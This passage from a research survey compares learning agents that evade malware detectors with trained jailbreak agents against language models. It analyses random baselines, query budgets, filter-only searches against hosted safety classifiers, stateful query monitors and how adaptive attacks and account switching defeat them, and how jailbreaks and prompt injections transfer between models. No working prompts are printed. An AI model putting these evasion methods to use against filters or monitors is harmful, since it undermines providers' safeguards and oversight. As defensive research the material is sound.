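The agent earns 100 points when an app passes and loses one point for every added fragment and every failed submission. It therefore earns 95 points for an app that passes on the first submission after five additions. This teaches the agent to succeed with few changes and few queries. During training, the program also forces a submission every ten steps, without penalty, because an agent whose early submissions usually fail might otherwise learn never to submit anything.

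REPLICANT practises on a surrogate, a detector whose training data differs from the target's. It then attacks the target with label-only access and at most twenty queries per app. McFadden and colleagues used seven kinds of detector, three sets of features and two training years, which makes 42 possible surrogates and 42 targets, or 1,764 pairings. They tested the attacks only on malware that all seven kinds of detector caught before it was modified, so a detector's ordinary misses could not count as successes.

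Every attack in the comparison had the same access to the target and used the same code fragments, except that an older attack based on tree search kept a smaller set of 662 changes because it did worse with more. A larger set of actions helps only an attacker that can find the useful ones. In a preliminary test, the tree-search attack fell from 51.8% with the smaller set to 34.7% with the full one, while REPLICANT improved from 76.6% to 95.5%.

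The random baseline runs inside REPLICANT's program. It chooses at random when to submit and which fragment to add, but the program's rules still exclude useless and conflicting fragments. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of the learned policy.

### What is left after subtracting the baseline

When the surrogate used the same kind of detector, features and training year as the target, REPLICANT evaded detection 96.6% of the time and the random baseline 62.6%. Over all 1,764 pairings the rates were 78.8% and 59.4%. The contribution of learning is

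96.6 − 62.6 = 34.0 percentage points with a matching surrogate,

78.8 − 59.4 = 19.4 percentage points over all pairings.

Random choice therefore reached about 65% of the headline rate in the first case and 75% in the second. Someone who saw only the 78.8% figure might credit learning with success that an attacker could mostly have achieved by adding harmless code at random.

Subtracting the random baseline's success rate can also understate the importance of learning, because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement. With a matching surrogate, the random baseline failed on 37.4% of the apps and REPLICANT on 3.4%. Across all pairings, learning cut failures by about half, from 40.6% to 21.2%. The remaining failures matter to an attacker who needs one particular program to evade detection.

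The gain also depends heavily on the detector. With matching surrogates, random choice evaded a neural network called RAMDA 82.6% of the time, so REPLICANT could add at most 17.4 points. Against DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, random choice succeeded 16.8% of the time and REPLICANT 90.2%. A defender who tested DRMD only with random edits would have thought it much more robust than it was.

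Both attacks did better against older detectors, as malware and ordinary apps drifted away from the training data. The gap between them narrowed from 23.8 points on malware from the detector's training year to 7.8 points on malware from three years later, because random choice alone then reached 87.6% and left fewer failures for learning to remove. But the share of random choice's failures that learning removed grew from 44% to 63%.

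McFadden and colleagues also adapted five older reinforcement-learning agents from Windows to Android and gave them the same fragments. Over all pairings, three of them scored between 56.6% and 59.7%, about the same as random choice, while MEME reached 73.2% and MAB-Malware 71.2%. MAB-Malware does not look at the app when it ranks the fragments, but it still achieved about 60% of REPLICANT's gain over random choice, so much of what an agent can learn here is which fragments tend to work.

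Some of REPLICANT's lead over the older agents may come from more training. It trained on 25,000 apps' worth of attempts, while the three weakest agents trained on 1,000, as in their original designs. This difference makes it hard to tell how much of the lead comes from REPLICANT's design, but it doesn't affect the comparison with random choice, which needs no training.

### Design choices in jailbreak agents

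In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a jailbreak agent's design matter. Their agent chooses among five general ways of rewording a prompt, and a second language model does the rewording. The researchers attacked four small open models, repeated each experiment five times and changed one part of the design at a time.

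The choice of reward had a large effect, but which reward worked better varied. One version scored how closely the reply resembled a reference answer to the harmful request. The other gave 1 if the resemblance passed a threshold and 0 otherwise, much like the 2018 malware agent's reward. The graded reward worked slightly better on two Llama models, while the pass-or-fail reward worked better on the other two models, reaching 63.1% against 46.4% on Qwen3-4B. When the researchers put filters before and after the model, the graded reward worked better in every combination. They suggest that when a target nearly always refuses, the agent gets too few successes to learn from a pass-or-fail reward.

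Longer rounds of up to 50 rewordings helped on the two Llama models, hurt on Qwen3-4B and made little difference on the fourth model. Training on 20 harmful requests gave better results than training on 5 or on all 520. Neither the choice between two standard learning algorithms nor a bonus for success made much difference. Longer rounds helped on only half of the models, although Mohammedalamen and colleagues name the length of the round, along with the reward, as a main driver of success.

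Doubling the action space from five kinds of rewording to ten made the agent worse, even though the ten included the original five. The researchers think the agent had too little training to learn which of the extra options were worth using. The older tree-search attack on Android detectors also did worse with a larger set, while REPLICANT did better with one. Results in both fields therefore give reason to doubt that more options automatically make an agent more dangerous.

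The study cannot show how much learning added, because its baseline was the harmful request with no rewording. Against that baseline, the better version of the agent raised the success rate from 13.8% to 36.8% on the smallest Llama model and from 16.3% to 63.1% on Qwen3-4B. Some of that gain must come from the rewordings themselves, and some from the handwritten jailbreaks the agent starts with. The measure of success is also rough. A reply counts as a success if it resembles the reference answer and contains no refusal words, but some of the reference answers may have been refusals.

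An attack's starting text can matter more than the search. *TROPT* (2026) studied attacks that search automatically for text to add to a request, and compared published improvements by adding each one separately to the same basic attack. One well-known attack combines a handwritten template with an automatic search, and most of its success came from the template. These attacks don't use reinforcement learning, but a jailbreak agent that starts from handwritten prompts also needs a test that separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of learning.

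### Trained jailbreak agents against random choice

A random baseline for jailbreaks has to make exactly as many attempts as the agent. A typical malware detector gives the same verdict each time it receives the same file, but a language model's replies vary, and Nguyen and colleagues got harmful answers from Llama 2 just by repeating the same request. An agent that makes more attempts than its baseline could therefore outperform it without having learned anything.

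*RL-JACK* and *When LLM Meets DRL*, two 2024 papers with several authors in common, replaced their trained agents with random choice among the same rewordings, and success fell markedly in both. Success also fell when an ordinary language model picked the rewordings, so the trained policy had learned something that the ordinary model had not. The targets included models such as Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

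In the more recent *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Lin, Niu and colleagues trained an agent to attack models that reason step by step before answering, using 17 kinds of rewording. On one model, the trained agent succeeded 96% of the time, while choosing at random from the same kinds of rewording succeeded 64% of the time. The table compares this result with the malware results.

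| Attack | Trained agent | Random choice | Gain from learning | Random choice as a share of the trained rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agent of 2018, general malware | 24% | 23% | 1 point | 96% |
| Windows agent of 2018, ransomware | 12% | 9% | 3 points | 75% |
| Windows agent of 2023, research detector | 53.8% | 36.9% | 17 points | 68% |
| REPLICANT, matching surrogate | 96.6% | 62.6% | 34 points | 65% |
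| REPLICANT, all pairings | 78.8% | 59.4% | 19.4 points | 75% |
| Jailbreak agent of 2026, one model | 96% | 64% | 32 points | 67% |

A gain of 32 points contradicts the prediction drawn from the 2018 malware agent, but so do the results of later malware agents. The jailbreak result looks much like those later results. In both, random choice achieves most of the success rate of a well-trained agent, and the trained agent removes most of the remaining failures.

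The close match with REPLICANT is probably a coincidence. REPLICANT learned only from verdicts, while Lin and colleagues' agent learned from the target's attention, which measures how much weight the model gives each word. An attacker can read attention from an open model but not from a commercial service. One result on one model is also weak evidence about other models, because REPLICANT's gain varied so much between detectors.

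Other jailbreak studies use different baselines. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) treats 70 known jailbreaks as slot machines, much as MAB-Malware treats edits, and trains a learner to choose among them for each of 15 models. On models with strong safety training, the learner raised the success rate by around 40% compared with the single jailbreak that worked best on average across models. That jailbreak is probably harder to beat than random choice, whose expected success rate is the average of all 70. The gain suggests that the best jailbreak differs from model to model and that a simple learner can find it.

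*Babel* (2026) tested two versions of an attack. One used a simple form of learning, shifting its attempts towards whatever had been working, and the other spread its attempts evenly. The learning version did better on every model tested except Grok-3. On two of the models, its success also rose almost in proportion to the number of attempts, whereas with plain repeated sampling each further attempt tends to add less.

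Random baselines are still too rare to establish how much learning usually adds. *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (2026), a review that McFadden also led, examined 66 papers for eleven common errors of method and found an average of 5.8 per paper. One of these errors is leaving it unclear whether an improvement comes from the learned policy or the rest of the set-up. It must have affected at least 28.8% of the papers at least partly, because that was the rate for the least common error. For jailbreak agents, the evidence consists of the two related papers from 2024 and the single figure of 96% against 64%. This makes it likely that learning adds substantially on some models, but it can't show how large the gain is on a typical one.

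## Query budgets, feedback and the detection of repeated probing

An agent can do better than random choice only by learning which of its attempts worked. It learns this by submitting files or prompts to a target, but each submission, or query, also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. The number of queries an agent needs therefore matters to both attacker and defender.

A verdict of pass or block carries little information when nearly every attempt fails. Information theory measures this in bits. If a share *p* of attempts pass, each verdict carries on average

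*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, which is 1 when half the attempts pass and close to 0 when almost none do. At the 2018 malware agent's success rate in training, 1.2% to 4.9%, each verdict carried about 0.09 to 0.28 bits. A score carries more, even when the file is blocked.

### Practice queries and queries to the target

The 2018 agent's limit of ten edits per file understates how many queries it made, because the detector it attacked had also checked its 50,000 training edits. If that detector had been a service run by someone else, the operator could have watched all of the training.

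MAB-Malware's agent has no separate training phase and learns during the attack, so the target receives every attempt it learns from. Song and colleagues assumed that the attacker has a limited number of attempts, since commercial antivirus products usually return only a verdict, and they allowed 60 attempts per file. They tried 1,000 files against each commercial product, so the limit allowed up to 60,000 attempts per product.

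McFadden and colleagues found that REPLICANT, which practises on a surrogate first, used an average of 3.6 of its 20 permitted queries per app when the surrogate matched the target and 7.4 over all pairings. The random baseline used 10.0 and 10.4 respectively. REPLICANT saved queries mostly by failing less often. If every failed attack used all 20 queries, successful attacks over all pairings took about 4 queries each for both REPLICANT and the baseline. With a matching surrogate, REPLICANT's successful attacks took about 3 queries and the baseline's still took about 4.

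Early automatic attacks on language models needed far more queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites one from 2023 that makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find one short string to add to a request. That attack uses the model's gradients, so the attacker has to run it on a copy of an open model, where no provider sees the queries.

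Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power when they attacked twelve published defences. They wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break, and they argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of graphics chips can break it in a day. This is a sensible standard for a defence that attackers can study in private. It is less informative about a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, because extra computing power does not let an attacker send more queries without the provider seeing them.

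*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports the largest query counts against hosted systems. The only feedback its automated search received was whether a filter had blocked each prompt. The search used about 660,000 queries (costing $330) against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 (costing $210) against the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5.

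| Attack | Separate practice | Queries the target sees |
|---|---|---|
| Malware agent of 2018 | None; it trained on the target | 50,000 in training, then up to 10 per file |
| MAB-Malware | None | Up to 60 per file |
| REPLICANT | At least 25,000 queries to a surrogate | 3.6 per app with a matching surrogate, 7.4 over all pairings |
| Language model attack of 2023 | 256,000 queries to an open model | None until the attacker tries the result elsewhere |
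| AISI's search, Anthropic's filters | None reported | About 660,000 |
| AISI's search, GPT-5's filter | None reported | About 800,000 |

The query counts for REPLICANT and the search against Anthropic's filters measure different things. REPLICANT's 7.4 queries get one app past a detector. The other attack's 660,000 queries produced text that also worked on harmful questions not used in the search, so the attacker would need to run the search only once. REPLICANT had also practised beforehand, in 25,000 training attempts of 1 to 50 submissions each, or between 25,000 and 1.25 million queries. The total effort may well have been similar. For a defender, the important difference is that REPLICANT practised where the target's operator could not see it.

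### Withholding scores and limiting rates

The simplest way to make learning harder is to return less information to the attacker. The Android comparison includes a test of this with two older attacks that normally use the target's scores to choose their next change. McFadden and colleagues gave these attacks only a surrogate's scores and the target's verdicts. Over all pairings, the attacks succeeded 61.5% and 56.6% of the time, compared with 59.4% for random choice. Without the target's scores, their methods of choosing changes had almost no advantage over random choice, whereas REPLICANT needs only verdicts.

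Withholding scores thus stops attacks that rely on them, and encourages attackers to develop other kinds. The same happened with language models. According to AISI, filters that reveal only whether they blocked a prompt defeat most earlier automated attacks, which need scores, gradients or a text reply. AISI then developed a search that needs none of these but uses several hundred thousand queries.

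Limiting how fast each account can send queries slows attacks that need many of them. An attack that needs *Q* queries and uses *m* accounts, each allowed *r* queries a day, takes *Q*/(*rm*) days. With a limit of 1,000 a day per account, 660,000 queries would take one account almost two years, but a hundred accounts less than a week. Any limit that ordinary customers could tolerate would hardly slow an attack that needs 20 queries per file.

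### How stateful detection works

Most defences assess each query separately and keep no record of it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed that the defender record queries and look for signs that someone is building an attack. An agent that changes a file a little at a time submits a series of near-copies, which ordinary users seldom do. The paper paired this with a separate defence against attacks developed on a surrogate model, since those may leave no such series.

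A typical system converts each query *x* into a short summary *h*(*x*) and measures its distance from the summaries of stored queries. If the nearest ones are closer than a threshold τ, the system treats the query as part of an attack and either rejects it or closes the account. Raising τ catches attackers who make bigger changes between queries, but also catches more ordinary users whose queries happen to be similar. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks such a system can detect at a given rate of false alarms. Earlier designers had mostly picked summaries and thresholds by hand.

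Malware makes the comparison harder, because an attacker can add a great deal of harmless material between one query and the next. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, therefore combined several signals. Their first signal counts the features on which the new file differs from its nearest neighbour among the last 10,000 queries, and compares the count with the average difference between files in the training data:

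*S*₁ = (*average difference* − *smallest difference*) / *average difference*

If two files normally differ in 100 features and the new file differs from an earlier query in only 5, *S*₁ is 0.95. An attacker can lower this score by adding many features at once. The second signal therefore counts the features that the new file shares with an earlier one. The malware has to keep the features it needs to work, so these recur in every query no matter how many others the attacker adds.

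Other signals check whether the file has unusually many features and whether it resembles the training data. To check the resemblance, MalProtect uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt version is less accurate when the file is unlike those in the training data. A small model combines all the signals to predict whether an attack is under way. If it predicts an attack, MalProtect returns the verdict "malware", as the detector would for any malicious file, so the attacker does not learn that a second defence exists.

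### What held up and what broke

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs, protecting six kinds of detector designed to resist attack. Without MalProtect, an attacker who had the detector's training data but saw only its verdicts had peak evasion rates of 84% to 94%. With it, average evasion rates were 13%, 5% and 6% on the three collections. MalProtect detected attacks after two to seven queries. Three earlier stateful defences, borrowed from other fields, left average evasion rates between 19% and 71%, and the one that achieved 19% also raised many false alarms.

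The researchers then attacked their own system with full knowledge of how it works, removing some features at each step to make the queries look less alike. Evasion did not rise significantly. This is encouraging, but they tested only one strategy, which they devised themselves, and they tested it on lists of features rather than working programs.

It is also unclear how much of MalProtect's success comes from remembering queries. For every collection, the signal that most influenced its decisions was the autoencoder's error on the new file compared with its error on the training data. This comparison uses no earlier queries, so a filter that judged each file separately could make it too. Part of the reduction in evasion is therefore probably due to detecting unusual files rather than repeated probing.

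Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, examined four other stateful defences, three for images and one for malware on industrial devices. They adapted six existing attacks to use a defence's rejections of overly similar queries as feedback for adjusting how much their queries differed. For each combination of defence and data, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 98% of the time, often where the original version had never succeeded. The extra queries would have cost between $1 and $18 on commercial services. Changing the defences' settings did not restore the protection.

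The malware defence was weak even before anyone adapted an attack to it. One of the six original attacks beat it 91% of the time, although three others never did. After adaptation, five of the six succeeded between 97% and 100% of the time, most of them with under 1,000 queries. These attacks treated the program as a grid of numbers, like an image, and limited only how much the numbers could change, which does not guarantee that the altered program still runs. The results show that the classifier and its query monitor could be beaten, but they are weaker evidence of how many working malicious programs would get through.

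MalProtect was not among the four. It might have done better, because it disguises its alarms as ordinary verdicts and these adapted attacks learn from clear rejections. An agent trained beforehand is a more serious problem for it. REPLICANT averaged 3.6 to 7.4 queries per app, and MalProtect needed two to seven queries to detect an attack. Such an agent could often finish before the alarm or just as it went off, unless the defence flagged its first file as unusual.

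Comparing each new query with stored ones also becomes slow at scale. With 10,000 stored queries, MalProtect took up to 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to check a new one, and the time grows in proportion to the number stored. A service that received 1,000 queries a second would replace that whole history every ten seconds, so an attacker could escape comparison by waiting. Some of the image defences store hashes instead, so lookup time doesn't grow with the history. Feng and colleagues describe one such system, Blacklight, which keeps a day's queries from all users together. The Blacklight paper estimates that an attacker who waited for each daily reset would need about three years, but the adapted attacks got round the defence without waiting.

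### Who can watch the attacker practise

All these defences assume that the defender sees the queries, which is often untrue for antivirus software. An attacker can buy a product, install it on an isolated computer and test files against it for months without the vendor knowing. If the product relies on the vendor's servers for part of its verdict, the attacker can test only the rest privately, but that still includes the static detector that most evasion agents target. Rashid and Such designed MalProtect for a detector that runs on the defender's own servers, which is less common in the malware research.

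The provider of a hosted language model normally receives every prompt, knows which account sent it, and can record the replies and what the filters blocked. An attacker cannot run a private copy of the system, so any learning that requires the real target has to happen where the provider can observe it.

Developers who publish a model's weights no longer host the model, so they can neither see jailbreak attempts nor repair a weakness once someone finds it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that users of such models can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. An open model is in this respect more exposed than antivirus software, because an attacker who cannot get past a safeguard can delete it.

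### Closing accounts

AISI concludes from its own search that defenders should look for suspicious patterns across batches of interactions rather than rely on judging each one alone. It ran the search on accounts exempt from enforcement such as bans, and says that on standard accounts the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban. It did not test how far the search would get there. AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI before publication, and both developed measures against this particular attack, but AISI gives no details of them.

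Banning accounts has a poor record against small attacks. One of the defences that Feng and colleagues broke bans any account whose recent queries are too similar, but it compares queries only within each account. The attackers moved to a new account after each ban, and needed between 2 and 21 accounts on average, depending on the attack. This is why MalProtect compares queries across all users.

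Account closures make an attack of several hundred thousand queries harder to carry out. Suppose a provider closes an account after 100 blocked prompts, and the filter blocks half of the attacker's prompts. A search of 660,000 queries would then use up 3,300 accounts. A determined attacker might obtain that many, but creating each account takes time and perhaps money, and the provider could notice thousands of new accounts sending similar prompts.

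A language model provider can also count how often its filter blocks each user, which is simpler than measuring similarity. The newer Anthropic filter described by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If those flags fell at random, users who sent 1,000 prompts would get an average of 0.5 flags each, and only about one in 6,000 of them would get five or more. An agent learning to get past the filter would collect hundreds. In practice, toxicologists and virus researchers will get far more flags than other people, so a provider that closed every account at the fifth flag would lock out some legitimate scientific users. But the gap between five flags and several hundred is wide enough that a human reviewer could distinguish these users from an attacking agent.

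Similarity between queries is a less reliable sign of repeated probing with prompts than with program files. Companies that build products on a language model send the same long instructions thousands of times with a different customer's question at the end, and ordinary users often resend a prompt with a few words changed. An attacker can also make the same request in completely different words. The published tests of stateful detection used images and program files, so their detection rates are a poor guide to how well a similarity check would work on prompts.

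### How long an expert needs

Researchers who test language models by hand often measure effort in hours instead of queries. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method, and over 7 hours to break the second, for which they had to develop a new one. Both jailbreaks were universal, meaning they worked across a range of harmful requests. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

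That forty-fold increase applies to one heavily defended kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team (its group of simulated attackers), described a model that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. He attributed the improvement mainly to the companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models had not become much more resistant on their own.

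In May 2026, the time needed was still in this range for at least one leading system. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the same team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. In another demonstration, the team's program sent thousands of automated prompts until a model complied. An hour of an expert's time can therefore involve a handful of queries or thousands, so hours are a rough guide to how many queries a monitoring system would record.

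*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the cost of jailbreaking a model in dollars. It reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each fell to a universal jailbreak for under $300, and that jailbreaking Grok in its weakest area cost only $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, so FAR.AI puts the cost of jailbreaking them at $14,000 or more. The test used roughly 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that it was deliberately not the hardest test possible. An agent that learns from each refusal might do better for the same money. The queries in the search against Anthropic's filters cost only $330, but AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks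 to reproduce it even with help.

### Whether monitoring should count for more here

Query monitoring should be more useful for defending hosted language models than it was against malware. Attackers could usually practise on antivirus products in private, which left few queries to monitor, and the best malware agent needed so few queries to the real target that even a good monitor might react too late. Against the strongest language model filters, however, the published automated search needed hundreds of thousands of queries to the target itself. Few ordinary customers would produce nearly as many blocked prompts.

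The advantage does not apply to open models, and it shrinks for any attacker who can practise on a good enough stand-in for the target model. A human expert who typed one prompt a minute for seven hours would send only about 420 prompts. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it with a single query each, so the provider has to notice the search before it succeeds or find the jailbreak afterwards by other means.

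The case also rests more on who can see the queries than on measurements, because the largest search used accounts that were exempt from closure. A direct test would run a trained jailbreak agent on ordinary accounts with enforcement switched on and count how many were closed before it succeeded. If the malware results carry over, an agent that has to learn on the target would lose a great many accounts, while one trained on a close surrogate would lose few or none.

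## Transfer from one target to another

An attacker who practises in private needs the results to work on a different target. Both the agent's outputs and the policy that produced them can transfer. An output, such as an edited file that evades one detector or a prompt that jailbreaks one model, is submitted to the new target unchanged. If the attacker has the policy, they can run the agent again to make new files or prompts for the new target, and the agent keeps trying if the first ones fail.

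Most studies report a transfer rate, η, the share of outputs developed on one system (the source) that succeed on another. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also defines a transfer ratio, γ = η/α, where α is the attack's success rate on the source. An attack that works 90% of the time on its source and 45% of the time on another system has a ratio of 0.5. Many experiments replay only the outputs that worked on the source, which gives higher transfer rates than replaying every attempt would.

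### Edited files on commercial antivirus products

Anderson and colleagues uploaded files from their 2018 experiment to VirusTotal, where 65 antivirus products scanned them. The agent had trained on a single research detector and never on these products. The table shows the median number of products that flagged a file before and after editing.

| Malware collection | Agent's edits | Random edits |
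|---|---|---|
| General | 54 → 26 | 54 → 16 |
| Ransomware | 52.5 → 16.5 | 44.5 → 9.5 |
| Virut | 57 → 25 | 56.5 → 20 |
| Adware | 49 → 18 | 49 → 21 |

Anderson and colleagues warn that VirusTotal does not show a vendor's full detection platform, so some of the products that did not flag a file there might have stopped it on a customer's computer. Some of the fall in detections may also have come from files that the editing toolkit broke.

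Song and colleagues found that over 80% of the files MAB-Malware developed against one research detector also evaded another, but the rate between research detectors and commercial products was under 7%.

One of the two research detectors applies decision trees to summary numbers, and the other is a neural network that reads the file's raw bytes. Despite this difference, adding harmless data to the end of a file can fool both without changing the number or names of its sections. The one-byte changes that fooled some commercial products hardly affect a research detector, which suggests that the products' static components relied more on exact matches and simple rules than the research detectors do. Song and colleagues inferred this from which edits worked, since they could not look inside the products.

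MAB-Malware's design probably lowered transfer too. The tool removes edits that aren't needed to fool its target, so the finished file contains little that might fool a different one. It also could not pack files. Packing was common among the successful files of 2018 and may be why they fooled so many products.

Attacks can transfer well to a commercial system when the attacker has a close copy of its model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested attacks developed on a model that differed from the target only in the randomness of its training. They worked, but had to change more bytes than attacks developed on the target itself. Attacks designed to fool several such copies at once were almost as effective as those developed on the target.

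### Transferring the policy instead of the file

McFadden and colleagues compared the two kinds of transfer. They had REPLICANT evade a surrogate and submitted the finished apps to the target. They also ran the same trained policy against the target, with up to 20 queries per app.

| How the surrogate differs from the target | Finished apps that evade | Policy's evasion rate | Policy's average queries |
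|---|---|---|---|
| Different training data from the same period | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Different training period | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Different kind of detector | 44.7% | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| Different features | 42.5% | 78.8% | 7.6 |
| Different period, detector and features | 41.3% | 73.0% | 8.5 |
| All 1,764 pairings | 43.3% | 78.8% | 7.4 |

Over all pairings, the policy's success rate was higher by

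(78.8 − 43.3) / 43.3 = 82.0%.

Part of this advantage comes from having more attempts. A finished app gets one submission, while the policy can try again after each failure. The policy overtook the finished apps within three queries on average, so an attacker with only one or two attempts might do better with a finished file. The random baseline, which also had 20 queries, evaded detection 59.4% of the time across all pairings, more often than the finished apps. So the policy's lead of 35.5 percentage points came partly from repeated attempts with random edits (roughly 16 points) and partly from what the policy had learned (roughly 19).

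Changing the training period made no difference, though the two periods tested were only a year apart. Switching to a different kind of detector mostly meant that the policy needed more queries. If both detectors use the same features, each code fragment still changes those features as the agent has learned, and the agent only has to find out how much change is needed to evade the new detector.

A difference in features between the surrogate and the target is harder to overcome. The RAMDA feature set has only 379 features, so an agent that trains on it learns little about how its edits affect a detector with 10,000. An agent that trains on the larger set learns many edits that change nothing a RAMDA detector measures. The hardest case was an attack on DRMD, the detector trained by reinforcement learning, from a surrogate that differed in all three respects. The policy evaded DRMD 41.1% of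 the time, while the finished apps evaded it 4.2% of the time.

In McFadden and colleagues' averages, the policy had a large lead over finished apps even when the surrogate and target differed only in their training data. Going from the closest surrogates to the most distant, the policy kept 76% of its success rate and the finished apps kept 70%, so distance hurt both to a similar degree. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that policies consistently transfer across detectors and features while finished apps do not.

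### Finished prompts on other language models

If language models behave like malware detectors, finished prompts should transfer well between similar models and badly between dissimilar ones. Published rates do vary widely. Lin and colleagues took prompts their trained agent had used to jailbreak Qwen3-8B, an open model, and tried them on two closed models. The prompts worked 64.0% of the time on o4-mini and 71.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompts from six older methods worked between 2.0% and 52.0% of the time. Because this agent learns from the target's attention, it must be trained on an open model before it can attack a closed one.

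Some rates are higher still. *Reasoning as an Attack Surface* (2026) developed prompts on o3-mini and Qwen-Max that worked 80% to 100% of the time on four other models, though on only a subset of a standard set of harmful requests. At the other extreme, *OTora* (2026) tested an attack that makes an AI agent reason needlessly. This is not a jailbreak, but it shows how far an attack's success rate can fall when the model changes. The rate dropped from 87% on the open model used to develop the attack to between 21% and 26% on closed models.

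Attacks that break a robust model usually work on weaker ones, but attacks that break a weaker model work on robust ones much less often. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured this for prompt injections in web pages. Injections that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model in the test, worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred only 39.1% of the time.

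A difference in robustness alone can produce this pattern. Suppose 10 attacks work on a strong model and 40 work on a weak one, including those 10. Every attack found on the strong model will then work on the weak one, but only 25% of those found on the weak model will work on the strong one. In the TRAP test, the injections that worked on the strongest model were roughly a subset of those that worked on the others.

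*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern with jailbreaks of open models, but the transfer rate depended heavily on how harmful a reply had to be to count as a success. Prompt templates that worked on a model with 70 billion parameters worked 92.0% of the time on one with 8 billion when success meant a harmfulness rating of at least 4 out of 5 from a judge. The rate fell to 24.0% when only a rating of 5 counted. Templates tried on the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, got that top rating just 2.0% to 4.0% of the time.

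People who write attacks by hand meet the same limits. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. They published 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models. Some general strategies, however, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Dziemian and colleagues note that the apparent transfer may have been inflated because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. An attacker who adapts attacks this way transfers a method of making them, much as REPLICANT does, instead of a finished text.

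### Why some prompts transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for the causes of transfer in 20 open models, which make 380 ordered pairs of source and target. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. They measured a prompt's strength on a model as the average harmfulness of the ten replies, which distinguishes a prompt that reliably jailbreaks the source from one that succeeded once by chance.

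To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal numbers with which each model represents them. For each prompt they listed the 100 others that the model represents most similarly. If *G* and *G*′ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models, their similarity is

|*G* ∩ *G*′| / |*G* ∪ *G*′|,

the number of pairs found in both sets divided by the number found in either. It is 1 if the models agree on every neighbour and 0 if they agree on none.

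Strong jailbreaks transferred more often, and a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were similar. Similarity favours transfer but isn't necessary for it, since no highly similar pair showed weak transfer but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier competition, likewise found that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses. The malware results are also consistent with this pattern, because the two commercial products with the most transfer between them both relied on the number of sections.

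Angell and colleagues also tested whether similarity causes transfer. They trained one model on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. This raised the two models' similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 in the most successful case. In all three pairs tested, jailbreaks that worked on the retrained model became more likely to work on the model it imitated. An attacker could therefore improve a surrogate without sending the target any harmful requests, which would weaken a defence that monitors blocked prompts. However, the experiment used only open models with at most 27 billion parameters.

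Developing attacks on several models at once also helps them transfer, as it did with the production malware detector. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) raised transfer to GPT-4 from 12.2% to 22.0% by developing prompts on a more varied group of open models. The same method reached 82.9% on GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which developed a single piece of text on one open model, reached 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. All of these targets are now several generations old, and both high rates were on versions of GPT-3.5, the weakest of them.

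### Attackers trained on open models

The closest parallel to REPLICANT's policy transfer is in *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026). *DACE* trained an attacking language model and a defending one against each other, then used the attacker against models it had not been trained against. To encourage variety, it divided attacks into 120 classes, by type of harm and style of rewording, and gave the attacker extra reward for attacks in classes it had rarely used.

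Training against one target also made this attacker more successful against others. On 600 harmful requests, its success rate against the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 24.7% before training to 65.0% after. Its average success rate across four models it had not trained against rose from 33.5% to 67.7%.

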